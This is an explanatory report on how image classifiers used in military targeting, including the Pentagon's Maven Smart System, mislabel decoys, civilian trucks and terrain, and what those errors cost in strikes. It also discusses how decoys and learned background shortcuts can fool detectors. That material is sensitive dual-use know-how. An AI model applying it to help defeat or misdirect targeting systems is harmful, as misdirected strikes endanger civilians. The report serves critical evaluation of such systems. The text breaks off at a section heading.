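# Telling targets from decoys in drone and satellite images: how machine classifiers err and what the errors cost in strikes

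## What the classifier decides and the ways it can be wrong

Armed forces collect far more drone and satellite images than people can look at, so they use image-recognition models to search them for vehicles, weapons and buildings. Knowing this, their opponents hide real equipment under nets, paint and trees, and set out decoys. When a model labels an object "missile launcher", the label is a guess about something that somebody may have built or covered to mislead the model. That guess may lead to a strike.

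A satellite image shows a truck-sized shape under netting at the edge of a field. The shape could be a mobile missile launcher, a decoy built to make an enemy mistake it for one, a civilian truck with a net over its load, or something of no interest, such as a haystack or a heap of pipes.

Detection means establishing that something is there, and where. Classification means assigning it to a class, such as truck, tank or launcher. Identification means determining the exact type and sometimes the individual vehicle. A detector is a model that both detects and classifies. It draws a box around the shape and gives the box a class and a score. The part that picks the class is the classifier. The developers fix the list of classes before training. If "decoy launcher" is not on the list, the classifier labels a good decoy "launcher" because that is the closest class available.

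How exact the label must be depends on how people will use it. Pierson writes in *Sensing the Threat* that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, but targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, its later descendant. Labelled images good enough for that are hard to get, and they become outdated as an adversary modifies its equipment and practises deception. Pierson's caution on this point carries some weight because she is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that studies satellite imagery, and argues for much wider use of these models.

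### The errors and what each one costs

Suppose the detector is looking for launchers. What lies under the net and what the detector reports combine like this:

| Under the netting | The detector reports "launcher" | No alert, or a reviewer dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher | Correct alert | **False negative**: the weapon survives and can fire |
| A decoy launcher | **Decoy false positive**: a wasted weapon | Correct |
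| A civilian truck | **Civilian false positive**: civilian deaths | Correct |
| Nothing of interest | False alarm: wasted time, perhaps a wasted weapon | Correct |

There is no agreed way to weigh these losses against each other. A missile fired at a plywood decoy wastes money and stock, one fired at a family's truck kills people who had no part in the fighting, and a launcher that survives may kill people on the attacker's own side the same evening. Trying to avoid one error can also lead to another. A reviewer who has seen too many decoys grows suspicious and will sooner or later dismiss a real launcher as a fake, which is as much a false negative as a launcher the model never detected.

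A single accuracy figure, the share of all objects that the model classifies correctly, hides nearly all of this. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects: 10 launchers, 20 decoys, 170 civilian trucks and 800 pieces of background. It raises 28 alerts, for 8 launchers, 15 decoys, 2 civilian trucks and 3 pieces of background, and misses the other 2 launchers. That makes 22 mistakes in 1,000, or 97.8% accuracy. A model that never raised an alert would miss all 10 launchers but make no other mistakes, so it would score 99%.

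Suppose a second model has the same results, except that its false alerts fall on 2 decoys and 15 civilian trucks. Its accuracy is still 97.8%, but if every alert led to a strike, it would hit 15 civilian trucks, compared with 2 for the first model.

Precision is the share of alerts that are real targets, here 8 of 28, or 29%. Recall is the share of real targets that produce an alert, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Both are better guides than accuracy. Recall exposes the useless model that never raises an alert, because its recall is zero. But neither measure shows which of the two models that raise 28 alerts is the dangerous one, because both count a decoy and a civilian truck as the same mistake. Judging a model for use in strikes therefore requires knowing what the 20 false alerts were.

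Prevalence is the share of real targets among all the objects examined, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. It depends on the place rather than the model, and precision falls when it falls. In a district with 1 launcher per 1,000 objects, the first detector would still raise about 20 false alerts for every 1,000 objects, but at most one true one. With the same software, its precision would drop from 29% to roughly 4%.

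The confidence score is the number that the detector attaches to a label, such as 0.9 for "launcher". It looks like a probability but may not match the chance that the label is right. If only 60 of every 100 shapes that score 0.9 turn out to be launchers, that chance is 60%. The threshold is the score above which a detection becomes an alert, so a shape that scores 0.62 raises an alert at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The invented detector might go from 28 alerts with 8 launchers among them to 12 alerts with 6, which would raise precision to 50% and lower recall to 60%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which errors went away. Pierson reports that US intelligence and defence organisations have only limited doctrine for handling confidence scores, so an analyst who sees "0.9" on a screen has little official help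 in deciding how much to trust it.

### From the image to the strike

The first step is collecting an image, and the type of image determines what information a detector gets. An optical camera records reflected light, so it needs daylight and a clear view. It also depends on outlines, which netting breaks up. A thermal camera records heat and can show a recently driven engine as a warm patch at night. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes as the aircraft or satellite moves. It works in darkness and through cloud and responds to shape and material, but the image looks little like a photograph. Drone video, which may be optical or thermal, also lets an observer wait to see whether anyone drives the object away.

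Detection follows, and then review, in which a person looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label. In target approval, people with the authority to order an attack decide whether the object is a lawful military target, whether the intelligence behind it is sound, and how much harm to civilians they expect. The strike is followed by a damage assessment, which is the judgement of what the weapon hit and what harm it did. An early mistake can persist through every stage, because a burnt decoy may look much like a burnt launcher from above, and the strike is then recorded as a success.

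In software, these steps can follow one another very closely. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations of the US military's main targeting platform. A possible target appears inside a yellow box. In the same interface, the user selects it, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result.

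Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack that follows a similar path. Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, wrote the story as a criticism. Software flags twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a man whose phone has entered the area. Software on a drone that then arrives overhead labels a truck, some large boxes or crates, and four "military-aged males". The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably linked to recent attacks and recommends a strike.

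Every visual label in that story except the last could be correct and the strike could still be a disaster, because none of the labels identifies what is in the crates. The analyst inferred that. The story is fiction, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show where a sound detection ends and an inference begins. The error may also come from old files rather than the image. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* judges that this was apparently the case in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

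### Three uses for the same label

A detector's errors do the least harm when it only picks out images for an analyst to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. If the detector flags a haystack, the analyst loses a minute. If it misses a launcher, probably nobody looks at that image, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept many false alarms.

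In a decision-support system, the classifier's label becomes an input to other software. RUSI, a London defence institute, lists the tasks in the targeting cycle that AI tools perform or assist, including fusing intelligence, classifying and tracking objects, generating and ranking courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. By the time a commander sees the netted shape, it may be a symbol on a map with a ranked list of weapons beside it, and the blurred picture that someone should have questioned may be a click or two away. A person still decides, but RUSI worries that, because people and machines work at different speeds, the machine's pace can end up driving the decision.

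A detector has the least room for error when it steers a weapon in its last seconds of flight. On board the drone or missile, it finds the target in the camera's view and corrects the course. Nobody reviews the detection, so the confidence threshold is the only check left. If an operator has already chosen the vehicle and the detector only has to track it, the main danger is that it switches to a similar object nearby. If the weapon searches an area and selects its own target, every type of error in the table is possible.

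Diplomats have mostly argued about that last kind of weapon. *This Week in Palantalk*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter, quotes the United Nations' description of a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 failed to produce a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on such weapons. The newsletter also points out that the description doesn't cover the AI already used in US targeting, because a person gives the order, so a classifier can influence thousands of strikes and still fall outside the scope of the talks.

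### From photo interpreters to Maven

In October 1962, interpreters at the US National Photographic Interpretation Center found Soviet missiles in Cuba by studying photographs. The centre was already exploring how computers could help, Pierson writes, because satellite film was arriving faster than its staff could read it. Automatic target recognition, software that looked for particular features of a target, followed in the 1980s and 1990s. It made modest gains, but a change of weather, light or terrain could still disrupt it, and analysts concluded that only people could read a complicated scene.

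Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, launched Project Maven in 2017 because the military's drone video was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Maven's core job was object detection. It used deep learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples what a vehicle looks like. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor.

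People use "Maven" for both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System (MSS), which CSIS distinguishes. Project Maven is the wider programme, which includes the computer-vision models that detect targets. MSS is the software platform that displays those detections alongside many other feeds, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS treats Project Maven as current, but DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) calls it "now-defunct". Separating the models from the platform helps in tracing an error, because a wrong label comes from a model, while an outdated map entry beside a correct label is a fault of the platform or its data. The large language models in MSS, which drew much press attention in 2026, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections, but computer-vision models do the detecting.

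MSS has grown quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 was to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 all the combatant commands used it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics and budgeting. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A licence that took effect on 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

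In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that MSS become a program of record, with a settled place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's sources complained in August that the department had said very little about its progress in scaling up MSS. The office that holds MSS changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Banner and Backbone.

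Allies are divided over adopting the system. NATO (2026) announced that its own version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June, and Poland has signed a five-year deal reportedly worth about $300 million, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*. Germany and France have not adopted the system for their own forces, according to a Reuters report relayed in TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

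Officials mostly cite counts of targets as evidence of Maven's success. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. These are large gains in speed and staffing, but neither figure measures how often Maven's labels are right. CSIS nonetheless writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) disputes the broader claim and finds no evidence that Maven's targeting reduced harm or became more accurate. The count of 13,000 targets can't resolve this disagreement, because it would include any decoy or civilian truck that was labelled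 a "launcher" and struck.

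## How a detector labels an image, and how it fails without any deception

A count of struck targets is little help in judging whether a detector labeled them correctly. That requires examining how the detector works. A detector can mislabel an ordinary truck that nobody has hidden or faked, usually because the image differs from the ones its developers trained it on, or because the detector learned a pattern in the training images that had nothing to do with trucks.

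### From a scene to an alert

A satellite scene is too large for a detector to process in one go. A scene 15 km on a side at 30 cm per pixel is 50,000 pixels wide and 50,000 high, while a typical detector accepts perhaps 1,000 by 1,000. Shrinking the scene to fit would make each pixel cover 15 m, and vehicles would disappear. The software therefore cuts the scene into tiles at full resolution. Neighbouring tiles overlap, say by 100 pixels, so that a truck cut off at the edge of one tile appears whole in another. With that overlap, the scene makes 3,136 tiles, in 56 rows of 56.

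The model then extracts features from each tile. It slides small arrays of numbers, called filters, across the tile and computes how strongly the pixels at each position match each filter's pattern. Early filters respond to edges and spots. Later ones combine those responses into larger patterns, such as a long rectangle with a bright rim, and usually work on a coarser grid. If one grid cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, a vehicle of 23 by 12 pixels takes up about three cells by one and a half. If a cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, the vehicle doesn't fill even one, so detectors for overhead images have to keep using the finer grids.

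Training software adjusts the numbers in the filters until the model's output matches the labels that people gave the training images. It keeps any filter that reduces the error, whether the filter responds to a turret or to grass.

Next, the model proposes boxes. Many detectors start with a few standard box shapes at every grid position and adjust them to fit what is there. With three shapes on the 8-pixel grid, one tile yields about 47,000 candidates and the whole scene 147 million. Nearly all of them contain only field, road or roof. If the model wrongly accepted one candidate in a million, the scene would still produce 147 false alerts.

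For each candidate box, the model computes a raw score for every class. A common method called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 4 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tank" become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model then labels the box "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.84.

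The detector usually draws several boxes around one vehicle, partly because the tiles overlap. A merging step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 23 by 12 pixels, one shifted 3 pixels lengthwise, share 240 pixels and cover 312, so their overlap is 0.77. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software would delete the lower-scoring box. Trucks parked tightly in a slanting row also have overlapping boxes, and if the cut-off is very low, the software deletes a real truck as a duplicate.

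Finally, the software discards every box that scores below the threshold, and the rest become alerts.

On drone video, the model runs again on each frame, so a truck's label will blink on and off if its score wavers between 0.48 and 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, describes this problem among Maven's first users in Somalia. The model detected an object in one still and missed it in the next. The analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. The shape of the marker also mattered, because a solid blob over a person could hide a weapon on his shoulder, while a box would leave it visible.

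### What fits into 23 by 12 pixels

A tank's hull is about 7 m long and 3.6 m wide. In an image with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel, it measures about 23 by 12 pixels and fills about 280. At 3 m per pixel, it fills only about three, because each pixel covers a hundred times as much ground. A low-flying drone with a resolution of 5 cm per pixel would record the same hull in about 10,000 pixels.

At 280 pixels, a tank's outline and perhaps its turret are visible, but much of the detail that distinguishes one tank from another is lost. A gun barrel about 20 cm thick is narrower than a pixel, so it appears, if at all, as a faint streak mixed with the colour of the ground. This is one reason it is so much harder to tell a T-72 from a T-90 than a tank from a truck.

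At 3 m per pixel, a tank and a delivery lorry of the same length both appear as a smudge a few pixels long. A detector can still label that smudge a tank with 0.9 confidence if most smudges of that size in its training images were tanks. The label then reflects what was common in the training set and almost nothing in the image itself. A reviewer can find this out in seconds by zooming in and counting the pixels.

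### Where the labels come from

People have to draw a box around each object in the training images and name it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, says a single Maven algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had several years of old drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and didn't work with current systems. The team had to get permission from one group after another to collect new footage. Volunteers from the armed services did the first labelling inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over, with varying success. The NGA now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone, but Manson says problems remain.

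Paying for more labels doesn't help when nobody has photographed the object. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that it is far easier to get pictures of pedestrians from every angle than of Chinese or Russian missiles. When Maven's developers wanted to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, they found that the Navy had been destroying useful data by wiping the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission.

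Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Pierson writes that relevant images are scattered across classification levels and organisations, and that the rules often keep developers from the data they need to retrain a model when an opponent adapts. She also stresses negative examples, which are images labelled to show that an object is *not* a target. A detector trained on few images of haystacks and pipe heaps has had little chance to learn how they differ from a launcher under a net.

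Images of decoys are probably the scarcest training data of all. An opponent has good reason to hide its decoys before a war and can change their design during it. When a decoy fools an analyst, the analyst labels it "launcher" in the archive, and the next model trains on that wrong label.

Developers fill some of the gaps in their training data with synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. These can show a launcher from angles no camera has recorded. But if the developers are wrong about how its surface reflects light or how crews park it, every synthetic image will contain the same mistake.

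### Models that need fewer labels

Foundation models are supposed to ease the shortage. Developers first train such a model on a large, varied collection of images, most without hand-drawn labels, then adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller labelled set. Pierson writes that these models have already reduced the need for large purpose-built datasets and transfer better from one sensor or environment to another.

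*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026) tested CLIP, a general model pretrained to link images with text, and SARCLIP, a similar model meant for radar. In early tests on MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of military vehicles, the models' pretrained features did far worse than networks trained further on the task. Pretraining may therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but someone still has to supply some for the weapon in question, and even a few hundred may be hard to find for a rare launcher.

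Vision-language models such as CLIP also let a user describe a target in words instead of choosing from a fixed list. The user can type "truck under netting", and the model finds the regions that best match the words. However, the training images may not have contained anything like that object.

Newer models that answer in full sentences can also describe things that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucination. An ordinary detector can make a similar mistake by drawing a box around an empty patch of field, but a fluent description of a vehicle there is more persuasive than a box. *RSHallu* (2026) offers a way to evaluate hallucination in remote-sensing models, and *RRS-10K* (2026) is a benchmark of rare kinds of remote-sensing image. Public error rates for these models on military vehicles are hard to find, and an average over airports, harbours and car parks would be a poor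 substitute.

### A new place, season or camera

Most of the failures on public record come from domain shift, a difference between the training images and the images the detector is later used on. Training fits the filters to pixel patterns common in the training images. When the season, region, viewing angle or sensor changes, the same vehicle produces different patterns, and the filters respond weakly or to the wrong thing.

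In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says that Maven's first models had trained on everyday images, including wedding cake tiers and bridal veils. On military footage, they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

Almost all the public figures for Maven's accuracy seem to come from Manson's reporting. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) took its tank figures from a Bloomberg article, apparently hers. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy* both draw on her book.

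| Where and when | Reported figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Share of detections, so precision was below 50% | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70%, then 30% | "Success rates", undefined | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | "Detection scores", undefined | The Wire China |
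| Recognising a tank, published in 2024 | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%, Maven in snow 30% | "Correct" identifications; test undisclosed | York |
| Ukraine, long after Maven's arrival | 10 incorrect detections per square kilometre | False alerts by area; threshold undisclosed | *Point, click, destroy* |

The drop in the models' performance in the Philippines is the easiest to explain. They had trained on images of people walking over dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines people were walking in front of green jungle. The objects were different too, Manson told The Wire China, so the change of background may not explain the whole drop. In Ukraine, snow covered both the ground and the vehicles.

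People quote the 2024 tank figures more than any others, but it isn't clear which of two very different targeting faults the published 60% reflects. If it is recall, Maven missed 40 of every 100 tanks. If it is precision, 40 of every 100 objects it labelled "tank" were something else, perhaps a tractor with a farmer in it.

Later coverage has also reported the numbers less precisely. By 2026, Air Force Times was applying them to "objects" in general and had changed 30% in snow to below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

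The soldiers' 84% figure also calls for caution. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline to compare them with. Someone must have tested the soldiers at some point, but the method and the images used remain undisclosed.

All of these figures are historical, and none of the accounts of Manson's book gives an overall accuracy rate for the Maven models in use in 2026. Manson reports that the Pentagon began collecting a huge number of images of Chinese vessels in 2023, and that its developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that the algorithm did so only sometimes, and that target recognition on board the new attack drones has not succeeded so far. Part of the trouble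 with the drones was fitting the software onto many different kinds, which is a separate problem from recognition. On a vessel with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking.

At ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, the 15 by 15 km scene (225 square kilometres) would produce 2,250 false alerts. Analysts might still prefer checking those to searching 3,136 tiles by eye, and Maven's defenders make roughly this argument. They told Manson that comparing the algorithm with a person was unfair because no person could look over so much ground. They have a point, and in some cases the algorithm was also faster. In one incident, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view before a drone strike. When Maven's team later ran its model on the same video, the model detected him in under a second. However, one video isn't enough to measure accuracy, which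 requires many videos, including those in which the model missed a person.

Retraining can restore much of the lost accuracy. After the invasion of Ukraine, the Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the algorithms. The scores then began to recover. According to Kraus, US forces began frequently passing likely targets to Ukraine in May 2022, about three months into the war, so the models were at their worst in the opening weeks. The new images may also have introduced a bias, because a model trained on tanks lined up along a road learns to detect tanks on roads better than tanks parked in a wood.

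Models also tend to become less accurate with time, which Manson calls algorithmic drift. The equipment, the landscape and the way crews park all change, but the filters stay the same unless someone retrains them.

People who know the area can often spot the signs of domain shift. Alerts drop off where other sources place vehicles, or become frequent on one kind of rock or shadow. Labels on video flicker more than they used to. A low alert count on the first snowy morning is poor evidence that the enemy has left, because the detector may be missing vehicles in the snow.

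### Wrong and sure of it

A detector often gives high scores to images unlike those it was trained on, because softmax only compares the classes with one another and doesn't measure how far the image is from the training set. Training also tends to inflate the scores. The training error keeps shrinking as the score of the right class rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so the software keeps raising scores long after the labels are correct.

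The best-known case is an experimental target-recognition model that the US Air Force tested. Air Force Times dates the test to 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an account of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The model first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. The model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its confidence was 90%.

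He didn't disclose how many images the test used or what counted as a right answer. It is also unclear whether the 90% was the average of the model's confidence scores. Suppose it was, and that 25 of every 100 labels were right. Even if all 25 had the highest possible score, 1.0, the 75 wrong labels would have had to average (90 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 0.87, for the overall average to reach 0.9. A threshold of 0.8, which looks strict, would have let many of them through.

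Simpson blamed the training data, and the account supports him, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two sets of data. The test can't show which of these changes caused the poor result. It also doesn't support the summary in Air Force Times that the model scored 25% "in real conditions". This was a trial of an experimental program, and a fielded system might do better or worse.

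A detector's overconfidence, which researchers call poor calibration, shows up only in a record of many alerts, when reviewers accept far fewer of them than the scores imply. A single image can't reveal it, because a wrong label scored 0.9 looks the same as a right one with that score. Someone has to keep the record, and the old record no longer applies once the detector is used in a new region.

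### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

*Detecting Tanks* quotes one version of a popular story about neural networks, in which researchers trained a network to pick out photographs of tanks partly hidden in woods. The network then failed completely on new pictures from the same woods. Somebody eventually noticed that the training photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

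The tank story is probably not true. The old paper that *Detecting Tanks* quotes already calls it a legend, and in other versions the network learns the time of day. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Ed Fredkin. In an email printed in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalls a meeting in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, at which someone presented a network that could tell a picture of a field with tanks from one without. Fredkin objected that one picture was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one. Nobody seems to have checked his suggested explanation, but over the years people came to retell it as the result of an experiment that had shocked the researchers.

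A classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the vehicle, and the best evidence of this comes from MSTAR, a dataset that the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. Researchers have used it ever since to compare methods of recognising vehicles in radar images. The vehicle fills only part of each image, and the rest is clutter, the radar echo from the ground around it. The problem comes from how the images were collected. If one type of vehicle always stands on the same patch of ground, a model can score well by recognising the clutter.

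*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* summarises experiments on how much classifiers rely on clutter, the ground around the vehicle. In one, researchers trained a network on clutter alone, with no vehicle in the image, and it still named the right vehicle over 40% of the time. Guessing would score about 10% on the usual version of the test, which has ten vehicle types. In another experiment, a trained classifier scored 98% on normal images. It scored 33% when the researchers removed the clutter and kept the vehicle, nearly as low as the 27% it scored when they masked the vehicle and kept the clutter.

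That comparison probably overstates how much the model relies on the background. A vehicle on a blank background resembles nothing in the training set, so some of the fall from 98% may be due to domain shift. A fairer test replaces the background clutter with clutter from elsewhere, which leaves a fairly natural image. Accuracy then falls to between 50% and 60%. This is still far better than chance, so the model is clearly using the vehicle, but a large part of its original accuracy came from the ground.

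*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) proposes using the background clutter's contribution to a model's output to measure how far the model relies on the wrong evidence. Shapley values, which divide the credit for a score among the parts of an image, are one way to calculate this contribution. Three parts (the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter) can be present or absent in eight combinations. The method compares the model's output across all eight and averages how much each part adds. A large share for the clutter suggests that the model relies on the wrong evidence, even if its accuracy is excellent.

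*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), however, found that a model trained on the vehicles alone recognised them significantly better than one trained on the full images. If clutter were only a shortcut on MSTAR, removing it should have lowered the score. Perhaps clutter raises accuracy on some splits of the data and lowers it on others. Both results still indicate that the background affects the label, and that a developer can reduce the effect by training on the vehicles alone or by pasting in other clutter.

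These studies show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in military use, because they all rely on the same dataset and mostly use small networks and single training runs. But armed forces collect images in ways that can lead to the same error. If most pictures of a certain launcher come from one test range in one summer, a classifier can learn to identify the launcher partly by the sand around it.

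A reviewer can sometimes catch background learning by masking the vehicle in the image and running the detector again. If the detector still gives the same label, the label didn't depend on the vehicle. A detector with this fault will also raise alerts on empty ground that resembles the backgrounds it learned, such as a bare gravel pad. An opponent who discovers which clue a model relies on can add it to a scene, and adversarial camouflage takes that idea further.

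### Objects that are not on the list

Maven's early algorithms labelled clouds as school buses, presumably because that was the closest class on their list. A detector can also reject a cloud as background, but it does so reliably only if it was trained on clouds as negative examples.

Softmax makes the problem worse because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. In the earlier example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 became 0.84 for "launcher", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.04 for "tank". Suppose the box instead contains a farm machine that resembles none of the three, and the raw scores are 1, −1 and −2. Each score is three points lower, so the evidence for each class is much weaker, but softmax still gives "launcher" 0.84 and leaves the other two shares unchanged. Some detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. This helps when a farm machine looks like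 nothing on the list, but not when it looks rather like a launcher.

Destroyed vehicles caused a more serious version of the same problem. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms couldn't tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, according to Manson. A person can see the difference at a glance. If the list has a class for "tank" and none for "wrecked tank", a detector that recognises the hull will label the wreck "tank". Without that distinction, the software was useless for damage assessment, and a commander relying on it could have fired a second missile at a tank that was already destroyed.

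Developers can add a "wrecked tank" category once someone has noticed the problem and labelled enough wrecks. They can also have the software report "unknown" when every raw score falls below a set minimum. That minimum is hard to choose, because a new type of launcher, or an old one with unfamiliar equipment bolted on, will also produce low scores. With a high minimum, the software labels the new launcher "unknown" along with the farm machines, and someone needs time to review those images.

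When a detector's label for an object changes but the object hasn't, the model may well have no class for that object. For example, it might label the same parked object a "launcher" in the morning, a "truck" at noon and a "launcher" again from another angle.

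## Telling a real object from a decoy, and finding a hidden one

A model may label a farm machine "launcher" by accident, but a decoy is built to get that label by matching what enemy analysts and software look for. For most of the past century, that meant matching how a real launcher looked in a photograph. A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this problem, because a model that has learned a launcher's outline perfectly will also give a perfect copy the same label.

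How strongly a feature indicates a real launcher depends on how much more often it occurs on real launchers than on decoys. Suppose 90% of the real launchers in a district and 80% of the decoys have the right outline. A matching outline is then only 1.125 times as likely on a real launcher as on a decoy. This number is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An analyst who sees a clear launcher shape may therefore feel sure the launcher is real, even though the shape is very weak evidence.

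A decoy seen from above doesn't have to be a very good copy. In North Africa in 1941, British engineers put canvas-covered steel frames on jeeps and drove them about as tanks. On Iwo Jima, American infantry surrounded what looked like a Japanese tank and found that it was carved from volcanic ash. A satellite image that shows a tank as 23 by 12 pixels would have lost most of the carved detail. A sharper photograph can expose a careless decoy by showing a seam or a sagging gun barrel, but an analyst needs another kind of evidence to identify a careful one.

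### What a radar image adds

A flat sheet of metal usually reflects a radar pulse away from the radar, as a tilted mirror does with torchlight. Where two or three metal surfaces meet at right angles, the pulse bounces between them and returns the way it came. A tank therefore appears in a SAR image as a cluster of bright points, many at corners of the hull and turret. A rubber or fabric decoy of the same size reflects much less and lacks most of those points.

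*Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) generates synthetic radar images of the ten vehicles in MSTAR, the standard radar collection, from three-dimensional computer models. A simulator searches each model for corners and gives every surface a reflectivity, a roughness and a dielectric constant, which describes how a material responds to an electric field. Shape and material largely determine the resulting image, so a metal object shaped roughly like a vehicle may produce roughly the same echo, even without an engine.

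A real launcher can also fail to match if its moving parts are in different positions from those in the paper's computer models, which came from the internet. A launcher with its arm raised has different corners from one with its arm down. Viewing angle also matters, because corners that are bright at one angle may be dark at another, and shadows change length. On flat ground, a vehicle 2.4 m high casts a radar shadow about 7.9 m long when viewed from 17° above the horizontal, but 2.4 m long at 45°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes a standard test in which a classifier trains on images taken at 17° and must then recognise the same vehicles at 15°, 30° and 45°. A poor match is weak evidence of a decoy if the radar viewed the object from an unfamiliar angle.

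In June 2026 the Danish armed forces tested decoys and concealment methods against the radar satellites of ICEYE, a Finnish company. Some of the decoys were metal and built to imitate a real vehicle's radar echo. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* says that a decoy shaped like a tank can look like something else entirely in a radar image. It says that telling decoys from real vehicles depends on image quality, repeated passes with the beam at different angles, and recognition software that can use the fine differences.

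This is ICEYE's account of its own product, and it gives no error rates. It doesn't say how many decoys there were, how many real vehicles stood among them, or whether the analysts knew in advance which was which. Most importantly, it gives no result for the metal decoys. The claim that a fake tank looks wrong on radar is plausible for an inflatable, but the metal decoys were meant to look real on radar. More than a hundred Danish officials attended, and the commander of the air force said afterwards that the satellites place greater demands on armed forces trying to protect their targets. He may well be right even if half the metal decoys were mistaken for real vehicles. The Danes wanted data to improve their concealment and ICEYE wanted data to refine its models, so both had reason to keep the numbers from an opponent, and their absence isn't evidence of poor results.

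Published error rates for radar classifiers on purpose-built decoys are hard to find. All ten classes in the MSTAR radar collection are real vehicles, so the 98% that a classifier may score on it doesn't show how well it would handle a decoy. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) mentions that the collection also has "confuser" images, which researchers use to check whether a classifier wrongly accepts objects outside its classes. This is closer to a decoy test, but a vehicle that happens to resemble a T-72 is probably an easier test than an object designed to resemble one.

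### Heat, shadow and movement

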